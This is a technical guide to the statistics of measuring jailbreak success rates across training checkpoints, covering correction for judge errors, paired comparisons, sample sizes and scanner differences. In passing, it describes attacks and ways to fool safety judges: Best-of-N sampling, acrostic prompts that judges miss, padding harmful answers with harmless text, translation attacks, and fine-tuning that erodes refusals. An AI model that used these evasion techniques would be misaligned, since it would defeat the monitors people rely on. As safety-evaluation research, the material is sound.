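Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and produce false positives. In the example above, the correction gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

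In practice, the tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If the judge scores n responses, and people label a separate sample with m₁ successes and m₀ other responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where p is the measured ASR. Suppose the judge scores 4,000 responses and people label 400 others, of which 8 turn out to be successes. The measured 4.7% has a 95% margin of error of 0.7 percentage points, but the corrected 2% has a margin of 2.1 points, so the true rate could be close to zero. Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from the FPR, because a mistake of one point in the FPR moves the corrected ASR by slightly more than one point.

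The tester would do better to ignore the judge here and use only the human labels. Eight successes among 400 randomly chosen responses give an ASR of 2%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of human labels, adding a judge helps most when the judge is very accurate and the true rate is near 50%. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they examined improved on human labels alone.

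A tester can also combine the human labels with the judge's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, favours a method called PPI++, which starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample of the test responses and adjusts it for chance differences between the sample and the whole test. If the judge marks 5.5% of the sample as successes but 4.7% of the whole test, the sample probably contained slightly too many successes, so the method lowers the human rate a little. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate.

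The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unreliable when the judge is hardly better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes TPR is greater than FPR. If TPR is 0.55 and FPR is 0.45, the formula divides by 0.1, so a two-point error in the measured ASR becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one.

The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. For example, with an FPR of 3% and a measured ASR of 2%, the corrected rate is −1.1%. Lee and colleagues set negative rates to zero, which is reasonable when chance explains them. But a clearly negative rate suggests that the FPR was measured on responses unlike those in the test.

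The formula also doesn't work for a best-of-k ASR, because false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge has an FPR of 3% and its errors are independent, 50 harmless responses to one goal will produce at least one false alarm 78% of the time. An attacker who never succeeded could therefore get a measured best-of-50 ASR of 78%. To avoid this, people can check the responses the judge flagged for each goal until they find a real success or have checked them all.

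### When error rates differ between checkpoints

A judge's errors cancel out in a comparison of checkpoints only if it makes the same errors at the same rates on each one. Testers often use one judge for every checkpoint and assume that its errors cancel out.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) includes a comparison where they did not. The researchers tested AI agents with and without memory of earlier tasks, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge, and had human labels for 855 pairs of responses. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

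| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to human labels | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Judge's TPR | 95% | 99% |
| Judge's FPR | 4.5% | 16.5% |

Memory made the agents less safe according to both the human labels and the judge, but the judge put the effect at 20 points instead of 11. Correcting for the judge's errors would not have worked if the tester had measured its error rates only on agents without memory. Applying those rates to the agents with memory gives a corrected figure of 32%, compared with 20.7% from the human labels.

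A smaller change in the judge's FPR can reverse the measured trend between two checkpoints. Suppose the true ASR falls from 2% to 1% while the judge's FPR rises from 3% to 4%. The measured ASR then rises from 4.7% to 4.9%.

Fiedler found such a reversal in a test of biology questions, which weren't about safety but were scored by the same kind of judge. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points.

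Training can change a judge's error rates in several ways, for example by changing whether the model writes coherent answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models and tested a checkpoint after each pass through the data. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some of the models answered safety questions in the same format, often with a single character. The judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. For one of the models, the measured harm rate rose as the text became less coherent. Incoherent answers can therefore raise or lower an ASR, depending on the judge.

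Post-training can also teach a model to hedge instead of refusing, and hedged answers are harder to judge. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), one judge was right on 98% of 120 examples of compliance and refusal. It did much worse on a set that included answers that seemed to comply but deflected or gave only vague alternatives. On that set, its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A judge designed to recognise partial refusals reached 0.81.

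Other judges make the opposite mistake and count a hedged answer as a refusal. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) studied whether safety training makes models withhold cultural knowledge. Three people reviewed 500 responses that a judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained a real answer. After the labels were corrected, the apparent effect fell from 20.5% to 1.9% for Fanar-1.9B, which often gave long, hedged answers. Results for most of the other models changed little. If one checkpoint hedged like Fanar and the next answered more directly, the measured refusal rate could fall mostly because the style had changed.

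### How much style matters

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues tested the effect of style in *Know Thy Judge* (2025). They had a language model rewrite 100 human-labeled responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful.

The judge from the HarmBench project missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were written as stories. Its false negative rate, which is 1 minus the TPR, rose from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma and WildGuard also missed more harmful responses when they were written as stories, while Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer but raised three more false alarms. Formatting the responses as bullet points made little difference to any of the four judges.

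The HarmBench judge also raised fewer false alarms on stories, with its FPR falling from 0.22 to 0.14. If the true ASR were 50%, the measured ASR would therefore drop from 55% to 39% without any change in harmful content. A tester who saw that drop between two checkpoints might easily credit it to better safety training.

Length had an even larger effect. When the researchers added harmless text after each response, the HarmBench judge's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to as much as 0.94, depending on how much they added. They did this to attack the judge, but a checkpoint that had learned to write long answers might also surround harmful material with enough harmless text that the judge misses it.

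These tests were small and used artificial changes. With only 50 harmful responses, each misjudged response moves the false negative rate by two points. Few training runs would turn every answer into a story, but prompts that ask for fiction are a common kind of jailbreak, and the judge could make more errors on those prompts if a checkpoint writes better fiction.

A judge's error rate also depends on the kind of attack. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven judges on ordinary Chinese safety questions and on versions rewritten as attacks. The judges disagreed more with the reference labels on the attack versions in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and risk category. One attack, which had models write acrostics, was among the two most effective in the study, but the judges caught only between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe responses, so a tester relying on them would have concluded that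 it rarely worked.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) goes further and argues that judges in adversarial tests are, on average, only slightly better than chance. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests unchanged and also used four attacks that reworded the request, added strings to it or randomly altered its characters. One attack, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

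People then labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or higher counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired outside labellers for the rest. The researchers checked 90 of the outside assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

The researchers tested four judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. The HarmBench judge was right only 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time on plain requests to Gemma 27B. A different threshold would not have made another judge, JailJudge, reliable. On Llama's responses, the probability that JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance) across the attacks.

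Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Dropping the hardest requests helped more, raising average accuracy to 70% on the 41 requests the judges handled best.

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of all the attacks. The researchers then multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of responses it marked harmful that people also considered harmful. Best-of-N fell to last place because its many attempts had produced false positives. This adjustment can only lower an ASR because it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed.

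The study's main weakness is how the researchers chose the responses. People labelled only those that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful, and they agreed with it on just 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22%. This selection left out the plain refusals that make up most of the output in an ordinary test and that most judges would easily classify correctly, so the results near 50% can't serve as error rates for a whole test.

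Still, a judge can be very accurate on the whole test and give a badly wrong ASR. Suppose StrongREJECT marks 100 of 2,000 responses as harmful. Of those 100, 22 are truly harmful, as in the audit, and none of the other 1,900 are. A second judge clears all 1,900 correctly but labels the difficult 100 at random, marking half of them as harmful. Its accuracy is 97.5%, but it reports an ASR of 2.5% when the true rate is 1.1%.

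In ordinary testing, judges' accuracy is probably somewhere between chance and the high accuracy their developers report. On the 100 responses in Eiras and colleagues' test, before any rewriting, the HarmBench judge was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 92% of the time. Both did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which suggests that their accuracy depends heavily on the mix of responses. The poor results on plain requests also show that responses can be hard to judge even without elaborate attacks, though the researchers sampled those requests repeatedly and kept only the responses StrongREJECT had marked.

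The audit covered only older open-weight models, none of them with special defences. A developer can't tell whether its own judge is as bad as a coin flip without labelling some of its own model's responses.

### Labelling a sample from every checkpoint

Labellers need written success criteria before they start, or they will disagree about what the judge should have done. The criteria should cover partial help, fiction, incoherent text, and instructions that wouldn't work. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, counted faulty instructions as harmful if the model had tried to comply. A developer concerned only with practical help to criminals might exclude them, and some of the judge's verdicts that were correct under the paper's criteria would then count as false alarms.

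The tester should draw a random sample of responses from every checkpoint, remove anything that identifies the checkpoint or the judge's verdict, and shuffle the samples together before labelling. Otherwise, labellers who expect the latest checkpoint to be safest may grade it more leniently. The sample should include every type of attack in the test, since the judge may be much less accurate on some than on others.

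At least two people should label each response independently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two researchers each labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each response, the judge's verdict or the other person's label. Their kappa was 0.65, so even careful people disagreed fairly often. The two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion before comparing the labels with the judge's.

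Checking only the responses where people disagree with the judge is less reliable than also checking a random sample of the agreements, because it favours the judge. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had reviewers relabel 84 such disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, and they sided with the judge on 18. This corrected some human mistakes but missed any that the first labeller and the judge had both made.

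When attacks rarely succeed, a random sample may contain too few successes to estimate the TPR. Testers can get more from the same number of labels by checking every response the judge marked and a random sample of the rest. In the example of 4,000 responses, people would label about 190 marked responses and find 72 real successes, so the ASR for this set is at least 1.8%. If they also labelled 210 unmarked responses and found no successes, up to about 1.4% of the unmarked responses could still be successes, and the ASR would lie between 1.8% and roughly 3.2%. Testers have to weight the two groups by their size in the full test when calculating error rates, because marked responses are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

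For each checkpoint, the developer should publish the judge's TPR and FPR, with the counts behind them and a margin of error, next to both the measured and the corrected ASR. A developer that can only afford to label responses from a few checkpoints could reasonably choose those at the ends of the main training stages, because response style is likely to change most between stages. It should mark the ASR for the other checkpoints as uncorrected.

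Sometimes a judge handles one kind of attack too badly for a correction to help. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports leaving one of its twelve attacks out of the numerical results because of a limitation in its automated evaluator. A developer who can afford it could keep such an attack in the results by having people label every response to it.

Whenever the judge changes, the developer should rescore the stored responses from every checkpoint. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave attack success rates (ASRs) that differed by about 30% for each of two models. Updating the same judge or changing its instructions can also change its verdicts. As Fiedler notes, a new judge doesn't require new human labels, because the tester can calculate its error rates by running it on responses that people have already labelled. The developer must therefore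 keep the full text of every response, including those that the old judge marked as harmless.

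## Testing whether one checkpoint is safer than another

A later checkpoint can have a lower attack success rate (ASR) than an earlier one by chance, even when the goals, settings and judge stay the same. The earlier checkpoint may have happened to produce more harmful responses than it usually would, or the tester may have picked goals that the later one happens to resist better. A statistical comparison estimates how large a difference chance alone could produce.

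### The same goals on two checkpoints

Suppose a developer runs 400 unrelated harmful goals once on each of two checkpoints. On the earlier one 48 goals succeed (12%), and on the later one 36 do (9%). The comparison is more precise if it accounts for which goals succeeded on each checkpoint, not just how many.

| | Succeeds on later | Fails on later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on earlier | 18 | 30 | 48 |
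| Fails on earlier | 18 | 334 | 352 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The 352 goals with the same outcome on both checkpoints favour neither. Everything depends on the 48 goals whose outcome changed, of which 30 succeeded only on the earlier checkpoint and 18 only on the later. With b = 30, c = 18 and n = 400,

difference = (b − c) / n = 3 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 1.7 percentage points

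The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.4 to 6.4 points. It includes zero, so the data do not establish an improvement. McNemar's test, which uses only the changed goals, leads to the same conclusion. If the checkpoints were equally safe, each changed goal would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and 48 such goals would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for the judge's errors, so a tester whose judge makes different errors on the two checkpoints must also correct for them.

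A tester who had only the two totals would get a wider interval, from about −1.2 to 7.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the extra precision from pairing "free" because it requires no additional testing. Pairing helps when two models tend to fail on the same questions, as neighbouring checkpoints usually do. Outsiders can repeat the calculation only if the developer publishes the result for each goal, or at least the four counts in the table.

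Based on the paired interval, the later checkpoint is also unlikely to be worse by more than about 0.4 points on goals like these. A developer who had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to one point could therefore keep the later checkpoint, but could not advertise it as safer.

If a comparison is reported without an interval, readers can easily take a failure to detect a change as evidence that there was none. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning made them clearly more harmful, while reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards changed their scores very little. The paper supports the second finding partly with high p-values, but a test too small to detect a real change can also produce a high p-value. The small size of the changes is better evidence, especially when reported with an interval.

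The two checkpoints must also be scored on the same version of the test. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and compares its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoints with later ones trained by reinforcement learning. For the largest model, accuracy on one test rose from 88.4% to 89.5%. The SFT figures came from old runs that the researchers had not repeated with their current evaluator, so they rightly reported the difference without attributing it to the training.

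### How many goals a test needs

Before running a test, the developer should work out whether it is large enough to detect a difference that matters. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For independent samples with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of goals needed on each checkpoint is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

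Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 goals per checkpoint. With fewer, the test would miss a real fall of this size more than one time in five.

Miller's version of the formula for paired tests replaces the part in square brackets with the variance of the difference on each goal. If 6% of goals succeeded only on the earlier checkpoint and 4% only on the later one, about 1,950 goals would be enough. The tester won't know these percentages in advance but can estimate them from a pair of checkpoints already tested. By the same formula, the 400 goals in the first example can reliably detect only a fall of about five points or more.

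Many published safety tests are much smaller than this. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which tests defences for healthcare agents, notes that a 20% success rate from 20 attacks has a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 42%. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tests software that protects AI agents, using 70 attack tasks for each of 15 combinations of model and domain. The software reduced the attack success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations by enough to be statistically significant. But each combination had only 30 harmless tasks, too few to show a drop in ordinary performance in any single combination, although performance across all 15 changed by about three points.

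A test with no successes doesn't rule out a low but nonzero ASR. If the true ASR is 1%, 300 independent goals will produce no successes about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of goals gives the upper limit on the true ASR, so showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 goals without a single success.

The usual formula for a margin of error fails here, because it gives a margin of zero when nothing succeeds. The Wilson interval, which *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) uses for rates near 0% or 100%, runs from 0% to about 1.3% for this result. (Its upper limit is a little higher than the rule of three gives because it is one end of a two-sided interval.)

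### Related prompts and repeated responses

The calculations so far assume that the goals are unrelated. Suppose a tester makes 400 prompts by wording each of 40 goals in ten ways. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse several of the others. If the correlation between wordings of the same goal is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as it would be with 400 unrelated goals, so the 400 prompts provide about as much information as 73 independent ones.

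The solution is to treat each group of related prompts as one unit. To compare two checkpoints, the tester adds up the differences between their scores within each group and calculates the standard error from the group totals. Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

Repeated responses to one prompt are related in the same way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Sampling more responses to each question reduces only prediction noise.

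How much this helps depends on the goals. If some goals always succeed and the rest never do, a second response adds nothing. If every goal succeeds 5% of the time, a second response is as useful as a new goal. Miller gives an example between these extremes, in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two responses per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more responses can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

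A tester with eight responses to each of 400 goals should average the eight responses for each goal, then compare the 400 averages between checkpoints. Treating the 3,200 responses as independent trials would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, is a poor substitute for repeated responses. It changes the behaviour under test and may not make the results repeatable. Latif and colleagues tested three methods of restoring safety to VibeThinker-3B and ran the zero-temperature evaluation twice with the same recorded settings. After one method, the unsafe rate was 3.0 percentage points above the original model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other.

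They then switched to eight responses for each of 200 prompts. That method's rate was 0.2 points below the original's, with an interval from 1.9 points below to 1.6 above. Their own method lowered the rate by 5.5 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 7.6. Someone who ran only the second zero-temperature evaluation could have concluded that both methods worked.

Graphs of safety over training can also make a trend look more certain than it is. Each checkpoint usually answers the same questions, so the wobble in the line shows prediction noise but no data noise, as Wang points out. Even a smooth line might have a different slope with another set of questions.

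Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can reduce how much scores fluctuate. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 coding tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which was not statistically significant. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. *Signal and Noise* (2025) also found that averaging checkpoints usually helped predict which of two models would end up better, though it used tests of ability rather than safety. Because users get only one checkpoint, the release candidate still needs its own result alongside any average.

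### Many comparisons and different training runs

Twelve checkpoints make 66 possible pairs. If all twelve were equally safe, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about three "significant" differences. A developer can avoid this by naming one main comparison before testing, such as the release candidate against the previous release.

For the other comparisons, the simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Each of the eleven steps between successive checkpoints would then have to pass a threshold of about 0.45% instead of 5%. When Latif and colleagues applied this correction to six comparisons of final answers, two failed. The correction is strict and will hide some real differences, so it is better to publish every interval than to list only the comparisons that pass.

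Developers can also first test whether any of the checkpoints differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models that answer the same questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles multiple comparisons, groups of related prompts and sample-size calculations, so developers don't have to code these methods themselves.

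Comparing two checkpoints does not show that one training method is safer than another. The interval in the first example applies only to those two checkpoints, and repeating the training with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the data, might give a different result. Suppose three runs of one method end with ASRs of 6%, 9% and 12%, and three runs of another end with 5%, 7% and 9%. The averages differ by two points, but runs of the first method differ by up to six. More test goals would not settle which method is safer, because the uncertainty comes from having only three runs of each.

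Large developers can rarely afford to repeat a whole training run, but they can often repeat a short post-training stage. Those who can't repeat even that stage should limit their claims to the checkpoints they tested. Latif and colleagues, for example, state that their intervals apply to fixed checkpoints with one training seed per method.

### Picking the lowest score

All these intervals are valid only if the developer chose the checkpoints before seeing their scores. The lowest of several measured ASRs tends to be below that checkpoint's true ASR, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. If every candidate has a true ASR of 10% and is tested on 200 independent goals, the lower of two scores averages 8.8%, the lowest of ten about 6.7%, and the lowest of twenty 6.0%.

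Testing all the candidates on the same 200 goals makes this bias smaller, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together. Larger tests also reduce it. But the ordinary 95% interval around the lowest score doesn't correct for it, so the developer still has to retest the chosen checkpoint or decide in advance which one to report. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, always reports the last checkpoint.

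Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, measured the effect of using test data to choose checkpoints in another field, intrusion detection. Intrusion detectors look for attacks in records of a computer's processes, files and network connections. They trained 40 copies of each of two detectors on each of two datasets and evaluated seven checkpoints of every copy. They analyzed the results twice, once using the checkpoint that scored best on the test data and once using the last checkpoint. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

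| | Best on test data | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS dataset | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Velox, CADETS dataset | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Orthrus, THEIA dataset | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Velox, THEIA dataset | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Choosing each copy's checkpoint on the test data nearly doubled the scores but didn't change which detector was better on each dataset. Most of the gain came from choosing separately for each copy, rather than from avoiding a decline in the detectors late in training. When the researchers instead picked each copy's checkpoint according to what had worked best for the other 39 copies, the scores were within 0.04 of those for the last checkpoint.

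Some of the checkpoints chosen this way may really have been better, and Moon and colleagues don't claim to know how well the detectors would work on new computers. The effect was also much smaller elsewhere. Across 30 configurations, switching to the last checkpoint lowered the score in 26, but the median fall was only 0.03. Safety developers can't use any of these numbers as a correction, but the study gives them good reason to expect that a checkpoint chosen on test results will look better than it is, and to measure the effect on their own models.

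### Comparing early checkpoints with later ones

A chat model learns during post-training that certain markers separate the user's message from its own reply. A checkpoint from pretraining hasn't learned this chat format, so it might continue the user's message, invent further questions or write something irrelevant. If the tester uses plain text for the early checkpoint and the chat format for the later one, the two attack success rates will differ partly because of the format.

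*Safety Mid-Training* uses the same system prompt for every model, before and after SFT. That removes one difference, but the prompt is the one used in training, so it may suit the fine-tuned models better. A developer can learn more by testing every checkpoint in one plain format and then retesting the later ones in their normal chat format. If the ranking changes, the format is part of the reason.

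Early checkpoints also follow instructions poorly and know less. The tester can measure this with harmless requests that are about as difficult as the harmful ones. Suppose an early checkpoint gives useful answers to 20% of harmless chemistry requests and 5% of harmful ones, while a later checkpoint gives useful answers to 90% and 6%. The attack success rate has risen by one percentage point, but the later checkpoint is far better at telling the two kinds of request apart. An attacker still gets slightly more from it, so the developer should report both rates.

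Latif and colleagues' results for the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, which skip the SFT and DPO stages, may be an example of this problem. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. The version trained to follow instructions did so for only 10.3%. The general version may have become more willing to help with harmful requests, or just better at answering any request, and we can't tell which from the unsafe rates alone.

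Another solution, which takes more compute, is to give each early checkpoint the same post-training before testing it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) did this with versions of a model that differed only in the last part of pretraining. Each received the same SFT, DPO and chat format, with three random seeds, which made it possible to trace remaining differences to pretraining. This is the best of these methods for learning how pretraining affects the finished assistant. It doesn't show how the base checkpoint behaves without post-training, which also matters if anyone can download it.

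### How safety changed in measured training runs

Olmo 3 is one of the few model families with safety results after every main stage of post-training. The table shows Latif and colleagues' SORRY-Bench results for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model alongside those for the Think model and for the AILuminate benchmark. The results are based only on final answers.

| | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
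| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brought by far the largest improvement. The evidence that the Instruct model then became less safe comes mostly from AILuminate, where the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. With 1,200 prompts, and treating the two samples as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is about 2.9 to 7.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise on SORRY-Bench is so small that confirming it would take about 6,500 independent prompts per checkpoint. For the Think model, the rate fell slightly on SORRY-Bench and rose slightly on AILuminate, but the rise is well within the margin of error.

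After RL, the Think model had a higher unsafe rate than the Instruct model on both benchmarks, and the paired intervals for the difference excluded zero. This comparison can't isolate the effect of visible reasoning because, as Latif and colleagues caution, the two branches also had different training data and objectives.

Safety can also change quickly during a single training stage. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They took 1,000 ordinary instructions with harmless answers and reworded the instructions to make the model more likely to refuse them. Training on these examples taught the model to answer where it would have refused, and this carried over to harmful requests.

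One experiment tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over 1,000 training steps and compared it with a control model trained on the original instructions. At the end, the control had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.04 and the other model had 0.94. This ASR is the share of responses without a refusal phrase, so it includes useless or harmless answers. A judge that scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 gave the control an average of 1.04 and the other model 2.47. The damage was therefore serious but less extreme than 0.94 suggests. It also appeared early, as the other model's average score had already reached 2.56 by step 300.

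The trajectory differed in another experiment, where the researchers added trigger words to the harmless instructions. When the words always came at the end, the model became more compliant early on but mostly recovered by step 300. When they were scattered, it recovered only partly. Testing only an early checkpoint would have led someone to overestimate the lasting damage in the first case, while testing only the last would have missed the temporary weakness.

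Some smaller differences in the study are hard to interpret. The team mixed in ordinary mathematics problems to try to protect the model. Adding 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 problems gave ASRs of 0.86, 0.81, 0.95 and 0.56. The drop at 2,000 may show that adding enough problems helps, but the rise at 1,500 suggests that single runs can vary a good deal. Such variation is much too small to explain the difference between 0.04 and 0.94, and the researchers found the same pattern in two other models.

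They also trained a model to respond to the reworded instructions with one fixed refusal. Its attack success rate fell to zero, but it also refused all 200 harmless instructions in a separate test, so they did not count this result as support for their theory.

### Saturated tests and falls that are "not statistically significant"

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it barely distinguishes them. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's standard test of disallowed content as saturated and says the company planned to stop publishing it. When the attack success rate (ASR) is already low, detecting the same relative fall takes a larger sample. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 independent goals per checkpoint, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700.

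OpenAI moved to a harder test set, the Production Benchmarks, made up of conversations that resemble real use. It built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. This leaves room for scores to improve, but it can bias comparisons in favor of new models. If two equally safe models fail on different prompts, a test built from one model's failures will make the other look safer. Models released after the test was built can still be compared fairly with one another, provided that OpenAI doesn't keep adding prompts that the older ones fail.

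The GPT-5 card distinguishes drops in score that could be due to chance from drops that probably aren't. When OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, with GPT-4o, it attributed lower scores in three categories to noise but called the drops for threatening hate and sexual exploitation statistically significant. Staff reviewed the sexual exploitation responses and found that they broke the policy but were low in severity. This is much more useful than a general statement that the models performed about equally.

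OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is less specific. The table shows the share of responses on the Production Benchmarks that did not break OpenAI's policies, so a higher share is better.

| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Other sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% |
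| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 100% | 99.3% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Violence | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% |

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 performed on par with its predecessor and that the regressions in most categories were not statistically significant. It didn't list the exceptions, and the results table doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of prompts. Readers therefore can't judge whether chance could explain a result like the one for extremism, where GPT-5.4 failed on no prompts and GPT-5.5 failed on 7.5%. If the test had 40 extremism prompts, GPT-5.5 failed on three, which could easily be chance. If it had 80, GPT-5.5 failed on six, and the difference would be significant under McNemar's test (p ≈ 0.03).

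Scores fell in six of the nine categories, and the simple average dropped from 93.6% to 91.8%. Each fall might be too small to distinguish from chance in its own category, even if a test of all the prompts together would show a real decline. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a combined paired comparison alongside the separate ones.

OpenAI traced the low score for hate to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policies permit these translations, so the drop of 7.5 points is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 is more hateful. But GPT-5.4 and the older models presumably received the same requests, so OpenAI should rescore the responses from every model and publish the corrected results.

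The developer should also check the other categories, including those where GPT-5.5 improved. Test errors can raise scores as well as lower them, so a developer who investigates only disappointing results will remove the errors that lowered the new model's scores and leave in those that raised them.

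## Comparing results from different safety scanners

Two scanners can give different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same checkpoint even when both work as intended. If a developer's scanner reports 18% and an outside tester's reports 24%, the gap may come from the attack prompts, the evaluators that score the responses, or the way each tool counts. Readers can't tell which from the two rates alone.

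### How garak produces its figures

Derczynski and colleagues describe four main parts of garak, which NVIDIA now maintains. A generator is whatever produces the text under test, such as a checkpoint on the tester's own computer, a commercial model or a whole chatbot. Probes supply the attack prompts, and detectors score the responses. Buffs change the prompts before they reach the model, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. A buff can turn one prompt into several, so two testers who report using the same probe may have sent different prompts.

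The harness in garak connects probes to detectors, and the default harness uses the detectors that each probe specifies, according to garak's reference documentation. In the sample report in NVIDIA's *Getting Started with Auditor and Docker*, a search for product keys scores the prompts that ask for Windows licences, while a toxicity classifier scores some of the others. A tester who switches probes will therefore often switch detectors too, perhaps without noticing.

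garak collects several responses to each prompt. Its ASR is the share of all these responses that a detector marks as hits. garak's *Reporting* also describes a best-of-k rate, called "hit@k", where one of the k values is always the number of responses per prompt. That number is ten by default, according to garak's package page, and seven in NVIDIA's example, so the two would produce a hit@10 and a hit@7 that can't be compared.

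Even tools built on garak can define the ASR differently. A preview feature from Red Hat, a software company, first sends every prompt unaltered, then tries a series of stronger attacks. According to Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, each attack is used only on the prompts for which every earlier attempt failed, and a prompt counts as unsafe if any attack works.

Suppose such a test starts with 400 prompts. Forty succeed unaltered, the next attack succeeds on 72 of the remaining 360, and translation into Chinese succeeds on 36 of the remaining 288. The overall ASR is 148/400, or 37%. Translation succeeds 12.5% of the time, but only on prompts that had already failed twice. Another scanner that tried translation on all 400 prompts would probably report a higher success rate for translation on the same checkpoint.

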